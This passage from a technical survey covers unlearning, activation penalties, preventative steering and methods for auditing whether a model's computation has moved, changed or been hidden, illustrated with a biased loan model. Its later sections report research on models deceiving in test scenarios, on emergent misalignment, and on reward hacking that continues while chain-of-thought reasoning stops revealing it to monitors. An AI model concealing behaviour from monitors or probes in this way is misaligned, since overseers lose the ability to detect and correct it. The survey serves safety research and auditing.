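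They took two other results as signs that the knowledge was more than superficially hidden. Linear probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer also failed, though they tried it on only one question in each of two subjects. But the method changes the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. The other layers keep their original weights and any knowledge stored in them, and a probe on the activations can miss that knowledge.

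### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal strictly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* For example, a method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 if the resulting weights would be the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the true year been 1949.

To test for removal, they applied unlearning to a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and asked about the rest. Retraining can't teach the model facts it never mentions, so correct answers about them must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. The recovery rate is

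accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate for facts the model learned in its original training was at least 88% for RMU and two other methods, at settings that lowered accuracy on other subjects by at most 5%. Most of the knowledge was therefore hidden rather than removed. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on some of a set of invented birthdays it had never seen, and its accuracy on the rest reached only 31.2%.

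The other two methods did better on facts the researchers had recently taught the model, with recovery rates below 35%, but RMU's rate was still high. Tests on recently taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is. Even a low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because if each were still stored in a different place, retraining on some might not recover the others.

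Doshi and Stickland (2024) similarly found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that, after RMU, training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the original performance. Jin and colleagues' later results with RMU are consistent with this.

### Why distillation makes removal last longer

RMU may leave knowledge behind because it disturbs only a few layers, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that even a model with ideal outputs can retain knowledge that it was meant to lose. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights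 still held much of what it had learned before.

Lee and colleagues also tested distillation, which trains a new network to match the outputs of another model, called the teacher. A network with random starting weights, distilled from the English model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. When the teacher had imperfectly unlearned a skill through RMU or either of two other methods, the distilled network relearned that skill more slowly than the teacher did. This is probably because the new network learns only from the teacher's outputs, which don't reveal all the knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights.

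Distillation copies whatever behaviour the teacher still expresses. If an unlearned loan model still refused some self-employed applicants because of their postcode, a network distilled from its decisions would probably learn to do the same. In the experiments, the result also depended on how well the initial unlearning worked. In an arithmetic test meant to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU left the model with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and only 62% on the others. Another method left 1.3% and 80%, and distilling from the model it produced gave a more durable result.

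Training a new network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Lee and colleagues trained the damaged model to match the undamaged one's outputs. A larger α made the removal more durable but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The method also slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, but it lowered MMLU performance by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair, since the text they used for it was only 0.015% of the size of the model's original training data.

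### Self-other overlap

Unlearning penalties move activations away from their original values. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, instead make a model's activations more alike on two matched prompts. In one pair, the first prompt says that the model wants to steal an item and must suggest a room to itself. The second says the same about a character called Bob. The loss is

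average of (activation on the "self" prompt − activation on the "other" prompt)²

at the output of the attention block in one layer. The idea comes from research on empathy in people. A model has no reason to deceive itself, so if it processes a question about Bob as it would a question about itself, it may answer Bob honestly.

In the main test, a burglar named Bob asks which of two rooms holds an expensive object that the model is also supposed to want. Pointing him to the other room counts as deception. Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference, but training them on the overlap loss greatly reduced deception. The table also includes a "Treasure Hunt" scenario, in which all three models were almost always deceptive before training.

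| Model | Layer | Deceptive before | Deceptive after | "Treasure Hunt" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 20 | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 57 | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

For Mistral, the training suppressed deception mainly in scenarios close to the burglar story. The larger models, Gemma and CalmeRys, generalised much better and could still distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own. In scenarios where the model and Bob had seen an object in different places, Gemma always named the place where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time.

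These results don't establish that the models became honest. In the burglar scenarios, the honest answer is always the room with the expensive object, which is also the room a thief would choose. A model that had only learned to name that room would pass. A scenario in which the honest answer was the room with the cheap object would help to distinguish this habit from honesty. The loss also compares activations in only one layer, so a model could keep different plans for itself and for Bob in other layers. In Gemma, the average difference between the two kinds of prompt fell by about 30% across the attention layers but didn't shrink in the MLP layers.

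### Activation consistency training

Activation consistency training also compares two prompts, but the target is the original model's own behaviour on the better one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with a "clean" prompt, such as a multiple-choice question. A "wrapped" version adds something that should make no difference, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. The loss is

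average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h₀ again comes from the original model and stays fixed. The penalty covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. Training on all positions had made the model behave erratically.

Before training, the researchers tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into the model as it read the wrapped one. With copying at all layers, Gemma 2 2B resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying at a single layer gave 65%, which suggests that the user's opinion influences the answer by several routes. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the model could still attend to that opinion while writing its answer.

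Training achieved less than copying, and Gemma 2 2B ended at 64%. Across models, activation training reduced sycophancy about as well as response training, a simpler method that teaches the model to answer the wrapped prompt as it answered the clean one. Response training was much better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Averaged over two tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time after activation training and 5.7% after response training. However, the model answered 88.3% of harmless requests that looked harmful after activation training, compared with 75.5% after response training.

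In Gemma 3 4B, training on responses moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, so an auditor who measured sycophancy by that distance would have judged the model to be getting worse when it was improving. Training on activations barely reduced the loss on responses.

If the bank used this method on pairs of applications that differed only in postcode, the penalty would discourage the loan model from keeping an ethnicity estimate at any later word the applications share. This penalty is broader than one on a single layer or probe. But the activations at the postcode itself would still differ, and the model could read them when it wrote its decision. The method also assumes that the model responds well to the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues had to leave out prompts where it didn't, because training on them could make the model consistently unsafe.

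### Steering towards a trait during training

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a method that seems to do the opposite of a penalty. Preventative steering adds an unwanted trait to a model's activations while the model trains on data that would teach it that trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied how it works. The direction they add is a persona vector, v, the average activations on responses that show the trait minus the average on responses that show its opposite. During training, each activation list h in one layer becomes

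h + εv

where ε sets the strength. The loss is the usual one for predicting text, with no penalty term. After training, the developers stop adding the vector.

Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" responses, such as advice to manipulate people, and added the vector at layer 20. A separate model rated new answers for evil from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary training, 33.3 after steering with ε = 2, and 2.8 with ε = 9. On milder data, ε = 2 reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect. Protection varied between traits, and a vector for hallucination reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

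Steering also interfered with harmless learning. When the evil responses were all in capital letters, a model trained without steering wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, while one trained with steering at ε = 2 wrote 50.8%. Stronger steering reduced the percentage further.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The paper compared the method with LDIFS, an L2 penalty on how far activations at every fifth layer move from the original model's. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to general questions.

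| Training data | No defence | LDIFS | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 20.2% | 0.2% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 24.4% | 1.8% |

Steering reduced misalignment by 96.6% on average, while LDIFS had almost no effect. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large and appears with all four datasets. But steering did badly in reinforcement learning. Training a smaller model on mathematics problems without the evil vector raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% at low strength and fell to 38% at higher strength.

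### Why steering can succeed where a penalty fails

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that with the vector, the model doesn't need to shift along the trait's direction to fit the data. A penalty might not have the same effect. For example, suppose the bank fine-tunes its loan model on old letters to applicants, all of them rude. Let h be the model's activation along a known direction for rudeness, and u its activation along another direction that affects the wording equally. Both start at zero, and fitting the letters requires h + u = 3.

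| Method | Training loss | Result | Rudeness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3 − h − u)² | h = u = 1.5 | 3 |
| Penalty on h | (3 − h − u)² + λh² | h = 0, u = 3 | 3 |
| Deleting h during training | (3 − u)² | h = 0, u = 3 | 3 |
| Steering by 3 | (3 − h − u − 3)² | h = u = 0 | 0 |
| Steering by 5 | (3 − h − u − 5)² | h = u = −1 | −2 |

The penalty applies to only one direction. Fitting the letters still requires rudeness, so training produces it through the unpenalised direction u, and both terms of the loss fall to zero. Steering by 3 makes the error zero from the start, so there is nothing to learn along either direction. This resembles absorption in gradient routing, where a removable region produces the unwanted behaviour so that the rest of the network doesn't have to. Steering by 5 adds too much rudeness, and training compensates by making the model itself more polite.

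Grant and colleagues' measurements partly support this account. Without steering, the training signal at layer 20 pushed activations towards the evil vector, and with steering at ε = 2 it pushed them away. After training with steering, the model's own activations lay further from evil than the base model's, as in the last row of the table. Steering also reduced a trait a model already had. When the researchers continued to train an evil model on evil data, its score ended 61 points lower with steering than without.

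They also altered the training signal directly, without adding a vector. When they forced the signal's component along the evil vector to point away from evil, the score fell from 90.0 to 0.5 after one pass through the data, so the direction of this component can determine whether a model learns the trait. But when they deleted the component, the score was still 89.6. The model could therefore learn to be evil without any direct push along the known direction, as it can through u in the example.

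The example differs from the measurements in one respect, because it predicts that steering prevents the trait completely at the strength where the training loss is lowest. In the real model, the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, but the trait score was still 63.3 at ε = 1. The score kept falling even at strengths where the loss was higher than without steering. The vector therefore seems to supply only part of the change needed to fit the evil data, and strong protection may require adding more of the vector than minimizes the loss. Grant and colleagues regard a full explanation as an open question.

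The idea of a removed incentive better fits inoculation prompting, a related method that adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards. The instruction did lower the loss on evil data, and deleting the signal along the evil vector didn't weaken the instruction's protection. But *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) raises the possibility that inoculated models learn to show the trait only when something in the context triggers it. Grant and colleagues found that the trait depended partly on context under both methods, since changing the system prompt after training removed most of the remaining evil.

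Tests that use a single kind of prompt can miss such a dependence. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but adding a system prompt about coding restored substantial misalignment on two of the eight questions. The experiment used ordinary training data, not steering, but a steered model could pass the standard test for the same reason.

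### Deleting a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, deletes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains. Again, the loss has no extra term. If the columns of a matrix A are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, later layers receive

(I − AAᵀ)h

in place of h. For a single direction (1, 0), this changes (3, 2) to (0, 2). According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its developers tested. It also requires people to interpret the entries of a sparse autoencoder for each model, in order to choose the directions.

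*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested a similar deletion on directions for a misaligned persona. Deleting them throughout training prevented broad misalignment, while deleting the same number of random directions left the misalignment rate at 27.5%, almost exactly what it was without any deletion. The effect may not be specific to misalignment, because the deleted directions overlapped considerably with one that represents the model's role as an assistant.

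In the same study, the deletion made no difference when it was applied to the weight updates instead of the activations, much as deleting the training signal along the evil vector had little effect in Grant and colleagues' experiment. Adding the persona's directions to the original model, before any training on bad data, was enough to make it broadly misaligned, so the persona was present from the start. Deleting those directions during training stopped the new data from strengthening the persona, but did not necessarily remove it from the finished model.

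In the rudeness example, deleting h fails because u is just as easy to learn. If u didn't exist, deletion would work completely, and a penalty would reduce the rudeness to 3/(1 + λ). If u existed but was slow to learn, both methods would seem to work until the model had trained long enough to learn it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports this pattern with a penalty on selected sparse autoencoder entries at layer 20. Misalignment returned as training continued with the penalty still in force. To locate the cause, the researchers replaced some of the retrained model's activations with the original model's. The results suggested that misalignment had returned through other directions in the same layer, which the penalised entries didn't fully cover.

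*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses this kind of circumvention in a two-layer linear network. Deletion removes a direction exactly, so the network can restore the concept only elsewhere. A very strong penalty on the activation along that direction has the same effect, because it also forces the activation to zero. A penalty on the output's sensitivity to the direction would let the activation remain but stop the network from using it. In the linear case, training follows the same course under all three methods.

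Developers can recalculate the directions during training. This is similar to updating probes regularly, which reduced harmful responses more than keeping them fixed did. In the rudeness example, developers would have to find u and delete it as well. Steering by 3 prevents the rudeness even if nobody knows that u exists.

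## Tests that tell moved, changed and hidden computation apart

A penalty on one known direction can fall to zero whether the behaviour has disappeared or has only moved to another direction. To tell which happened, an auditor can compare outputs, probes and activations before and after training, ablate parts of the network, and try to bring the behaviour back.

### Comparing outputs

A single input with a different output proves a functional change, as long as the model doesn't pick its outputs at random. Matching outputs on a sample are weaker evidence that the function is unchanged. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 random applications through the original loan model and the retrained one, and every decision matches. If the models disagreed on 0.3% of such applications, a sample of 1,000 would contain no disagreements about 5% of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A bank with 100,000 applications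 a year could therefore still have about 300 changed decisions.

That bound covers only applications like those in the sample, so the auditor should add unusual ones. The most useful are applications on which rival explanations predict different decisions. The auditor should also compare decisions one by one, because thirty new refusals and thirty new approvals would leave the approval rate unchanged.

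Outputs show whether the bias continues on the tested applications, but not whether the bank's other tools still detect it.

### The old probe and a fresh one

The auditor can apply the old probe unchanged to the retrained model, then train a new probe on the new activations. AUROC is a convenient score for both. Here it is the chance that the probe ranks a random applicant from a minority district above a random applicant from elsewhere, and guessing scores 0.5.

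Large changes in activations don't always break a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on a reasoning model's answers. In the successors, the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC of the base models' probes fell by at most 0.015 on two sets of prompts. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's direction, and a rotation of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the original separation along it.

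Further training can also ruin a probe without removing what it used to detect. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Dingeto ran the same text through the earlier and later versions of the model and fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) between the two sets of activations. Fitting the map required no labels, and with it the old probes worked as well as before in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

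Even a change to the prompt can make an existing probe fail. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studied models adapted through trained prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, a probe scored between 0.77 and 0.83 under the original prompt but between 0.16 and 0.73 after adaptation, while newly trained probes scored between 0.74 and 0.80. Padding of the same length lowered the old probe's scores in a similar way, so its failure didn't show that the model had learned anything.

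Sometimes only the probe's threshold is wrong. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against a fixed probe lowered its scores on both harmful and harmless text until the harmful text fell below the threshold, but the two kinds of text remained separable. If every score falls by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, so the auditor should also check how many cases the probe flags.

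A low score from a fresh probe shows only that this kind of probe can't detect the property at that layer, and a high score may come from something simpler than the property itself. Tsatsos therefore compared the probes with classifiers that used only the prompt's text. The probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher on one set of prompts and 0.03 to 0.20 higher on the other, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The loan model takes the postcode as an input, so a probe might detect the district even in an unbiased model. The auditor therefore needs to compare the loan model's probe score with the score from an unbiased model.

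### A worked case

Suppose a penalty lowers the old layer-6 probe's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.52. The auditor trains a fresh linear probe on layer 6 and reruns the 1,000 pairs of applications, including the 80 pairs in which the two applications originally received different decisions. The auditor also counts how many of the 2,000 individual decisions have changed.

| Fresh probe's AUROC | Pairs that differ | Changed decisions | Reading |
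|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 80 | 0 | Moved, and hidden from the old probe only |
| 0.53 | 80 | 0 | Moved, and hidden from fresh linear probes on layer 6 too |
| 0.94 | 80 | 60 | Changed and hidden: the bias continues but affects different applicants |
| 0.53 | 5 | 75 | Changed: the bias has mostly gone on these applications |
| 0.94 | 5 | 75 | Changed here, but undecided whether the model still uses the estimate elsewhere |
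| 0.75 | 40 | 40 | Changed, but undecided how much of the estimate is gone and how much is hidden |

The old probe scores 0.52 in every row, so its score can't distinguish a fair model from one as biased as before. The label "moved" is also provisional, because it is based on 2,000 decisions.

A fresh score of 0.94 with only five differing pairs resembles the earlier result of training against regularly updated probes. Ablation and relearning can then help determine whether the computation was moved, changed or hidden.

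### Ablating the suspected component

The auditor could delete the direction that the fresh probe found and rerun a wide range of applications. If no decision changes, the model probably doesn't use the estimate. If decisions change mainly for self-employed applicants from minority districts, the bias probably continues for that group. Deleting random directions as a control, as Senthil Kumar did with random edges, shows how much damage any deletion would do.

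The result depends on what replaces the deleted activation. Let the activation e be 1 for the 30% of applicants who live in minority districts and 0 for the rest, and let the model deduct 2e points. For an applicant with e = 1, setting e to zero removes the whole 2-point deduction. Setting it to its average, 0.3, removes 1.4 points, and copying the value from another applicant in a minority district removes nothing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore treats the three methods as different doses of one intervention.

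Ablation can also underestimate a component's effect because the rest of the network compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect. Dropout could not explain this, since the model was trained without it. The compensation was usually incomplete, so ablation could still detect part of the disabled layer's effect. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, some apparent compensation comes from components that were already opposing the ablated one. Suppose the ethnicity estimate deducts three points from the score and a later neuron that responds to it adds one back. Deleting the estimate removes both effects, so the score rises by only two points, although the estimate itself had deducted three.

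### When an intervention creates unnatural activations

An ablation or a swap can put the network in a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common methods do this, and distinguished harmless cases from pernicious ones.

Divergence from the activations that real inputs produce is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. If the approval score is 3c − 2e, raising c by 2 adds 6 and raising e by 3 subtracts 6, so the score stays the same even if no real applicant has those activations.

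Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small example with four activations and three ReLU neurons, where any positive output means class A. The third neuron computes relu(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). Inputs of class A give activations of (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The third neuron outputs zero for all four of these vectors.

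A common intervention adds the difference between the two classes' averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to an input of class B. The first input of class B becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third neuron now outputs 0.5 while the other two output zero. The network outputs "A", as expected if the intervention had worked through the normal mechanism, but this output comes entirely from a neuron that no natural input activates.

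Whether this matters depends on the claim being made. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues contrast finding "a" pathway that does something with finding "the" pathway. The intervention above supports only the first claim, but an auditor who wants to know how the loan model makes its actual decisions needs the second.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect these cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and confirmed that the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which interventions depended on them. On a pronoun task, they tried to identify interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway by measuring the distance between the altered activations and the nearest natural ones. This gave an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, because these interventions were,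 if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

In a better test, Liu and Chen held each neuron further along the network within the range it takes on natural inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

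Methods that search for a successful intervention are especially likely to find hidden pathways. Liu and Chen used one to search for the direction that controlled pronouns when the more visible kinds of planted pathway were present, and 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting where the search had to avoid the main direction. The problem therefore seems uncommon in ordinary interventions, though this check would miss pathways that keep every neuron within its usual range.

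### Random and adversarial ablation

Ablating one fixed set of components can miss effects that cancel each other out. Parameter decomposition tests many combinations instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early version that splits a network's weights into components, with as few as possible that should matter for any one input. The components have to add up to the original weights, because different weights could produce the same behaviour.

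A later version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), uses random ablations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added adversarial ones. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. For every input, a separate network gives part c an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The method then rebuilds the matrix as

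W′ = sum over parts of m_c × part c, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

and penalises the KL divergence between the outputs of the rebuilt and original networks. An essential part has g_c = 1 and must stay whole. An unimportant part has g_c = 0, so the method can remove any fraction of it. In random ablation, each m_c takes a random value in its range. In adversarial ablation, gradient ascent looks for the values that do the most damage.

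Suppose retraining leaves the loan model's two-point deduction in place but adds a second part that returns two points to salaried applicants. If all the auditor's pairs come from salaried applicants, every pair now matches. The table shows the effect on a salaried applicant from a minority district if the decomposition labels both parts unimportant.

| Ablation | Fraction of deduction kept | Fraction of refund kept | Size of change in score |
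|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, removing both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.67 on average |
| Adversarial | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Fixed ablation wrongly suggests that neither part matters. The other two tests show that this is false, and an auditor who then tested self-employed applicants would find that the network still applies the deduction.

Random ablation can miss effects that add up only when a rare combination of parts is removed. If 50 parts each raise the score by 0.1 and another 50 each lower it by 0.1, random masks typically shift the score by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only the parts that raise it lowers the score by 5.

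Bushnaq and colleagues describe another failure that testing combinations prevents. Someone could invent a separate component for each training example that produces the right output for that example alone. With all the other components removed, this lookup table would match the network perfectly but reveal nothing about how it works. It stops matching when other components stay partly active, because they interfere.

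Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights. On average, about 205 of some 10,000 active parts were important for each token. Randomly ablating the unimportant parts raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. Adversarial ablation did much more damage, with a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts still matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because an adversary can build a large effect out of random interference from parts that the model hardly uses.

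### Comparing activations and measuring the speed of return

Activations can show what training changed even when nobody knows where to look. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. The researchers averaged the difference between each model's activations before and after fine-tuning over the first five tokens of unrelated web text. They could identify the subject of the training by translating that difference into words or by adding it to the model's activations as it wrote. An AI agent given this information identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

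Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed these traces. A readable difference is therefore a useful lead, but its absence isn't evidence that nothing changed. A large difference doesn't prove a functional change either, since moving the computation can be enough to produce that difference.

Relearning tests whether anything remains that the other tests missed. The auditor could train the retrained loan model on a few of the old biased files and count the steps until 80 pairs differ again. That count means little without a control, such as a similar model that never saw biased files. If the control needs 400 steps and the retrained model needs 50, the retrained model probably kept much of the old computation. In the unlearning experiments described earlier, models relearned quickly in this way even when their outputs had looked clean.

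How quickly a model relearns forgotten facts also depends on the training text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared harmless text on the same topic as the forgotten facts with harmless text of similar sentence structure. After one unlearning method, the text on the same topic restored nothing even after many steps, while the text with similar structure restored the forgotten keywords after a few. An auditor who tried only text on the same topic would have concluded that the facts were gone. Slow relearning should therefore count as evidence of removal only if it occurs with several kinds of text.

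### Matching outputs, different mechanisms

The auditor may also want to replace part of a network with something more readable, which raises the question of whether a replacement with the same outputs works in the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple case where it doesn't. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for a layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Olah's original network computes the absolute value of each input separately:

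yᵢ = relu(xᵢ) + relu(−xᵢ)

Transcoders trained on varied inputs found this solution easily. Olah then made a single input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer at once. This lowered the sparsity penalty, because handling the input normally takes three active features and memorising it takes one. The penalty was meant to make the transcoder readable, but it also led the transcoder to learn a mechanism that the original network lacked.

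Small changes to the input distinguish the memorising feature from the correct computation. Suppose the feature outputs relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) in each of the first three positions. For the repeated input, it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If x₁ rises to 1.1, the correct output is (1.1, 1, 1), but the feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Olah therefore added a penalty on differences between the two Jacobians, the tables of how strongly each output responds to each input. This removed the memorising feature in the toy model. Olah presents the work as very preliminary. He notes that a transcoder might manipulate its Jacobian and that superposition could make an exact match undesirable.

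Many explanations can fit the same fixed network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the XOR task. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that solved the task perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They also started from two different algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

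The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. Large language models learn many tasks, so the problem may be less severe there, but nobody has shown that it disappears. An auditor who finds one circuit before retraining and a different one afterwards therefore hasn't proved that anything moved, because the search might return different circuits even for the same network. Running the search several times on the original model would show how much variation to expect.

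### When an old map stops working

A tool can fail because computation has moved, even when nobody trained the network to evade it. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during ordinary fine-tuning. They measured each connection's effect on the output before and after, and summed the changes. Circuits shifted substantially, even for tasks the model had already mastered. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs.

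Some of this movement may be an artefact of the search. Chen and colleagues also compared circuits found from different samples of the same data, and the attention parts, which had seemed to move most, agreed less across samples than the MLP parts.

Chen and colleagues' practical test is more persuasive. Many developers find the components responsible for a task, then train only those. On an arithmetic task, Chen and colleagues trained the 800 components in the original model's circuit and froze the rest. This worked better than training everything, but no better than training 800 components chosen at random. When they used the circuit found after a full round of fine-tuning, performance clearly improved on both arithmetic and the general task they wanted to preserve. The old circuit had failed because it was out of date, but a developer can find the new one only by fine-tuning the model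 first.

Refitting the tool is enough when the information is still in a form that the same kind of tool can read. After a rotation, for example, the bank can train a new linear probe on labelled applications. If it has no labels but still has the old model, it can run the same applications through both models and fit a map between their activations, as Dingeto did. If training continues, the bank has to repeat this, and each time it should ablate the new direction to check that the model uses it.

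Refitting a tool doesn't help when the information has left the activations it reads. In another of Dingeto's experiments, training moved a model's activations closer to their reconstructions from written explanations. Fresh probes then lost accuracy too, although the model predicted text as well as before. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone, but linear probes can't rule out that it remained in a nonlinear form. If the loan model's fresh probe fails while 80 pairs still differ, the auditor has to look in other layers or use nonlinear probes, and judge the model by its decisions in the meantime.

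## Training on the signals that overseers rely on

The auditor has to judge the loan model by its decisions alone when every other source of evidence has failed. Developers can cause this failure by training a model on the same signals they use to check it. Researchers have documented the problem most clearly in chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Overseers often use a second language model, called a monitor, to search this text for signs of misbehaviour.

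### Penalties on written reasoning

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with a reward that included the verdict of a monitor reading its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) recounts that this can produce reasoning in which the monitor no longer detects bad behaviour, although the behaviour continues. Other researchers later replicated the result with a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model exploited flaws in its tasks almost as often as it could, while the monitor flagged almost none of its reasoning. The same pattern appeared on tasks not used in training, though the researchers showed the clearest of four runs.

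Google found a milder effect in a small experimental run, according to figures from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). When training put pressure on the reasoning, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cases in which the model's reasoning gave no hint of the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

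Companies have also trained on reasoning by accident. OpenAI discovered that the language models that help set its rewards could read the reasoning during some training of recent models. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can catch what a model does), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and adds that Anthropic made the same mistake with several models. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would visibly reduce monitorability.

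### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

OpenAI's proposed remedy was to grade only a model's outputs, not its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that this can still make the reasoning less informative, in two ways. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise to writing safe-looking reasoning. Reasoning also influences the output that follows it, so rewarding good outputs reinforces whatever reasoning tends to precede them.

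For example, suppose a grader reads only the loan model's letters to applicants and rejects any that mention the applicant's district. The letters mention the district 40% of the time when the model's reasoning discusses it and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If an accepted letter gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, the average reward is 0.6 when the reasoning discusses the district and 0.9 when it doesn't. Training then favours reasoning that leaves out the district, even though the grader never sees the reasoning. The decisions may be as biased as before.

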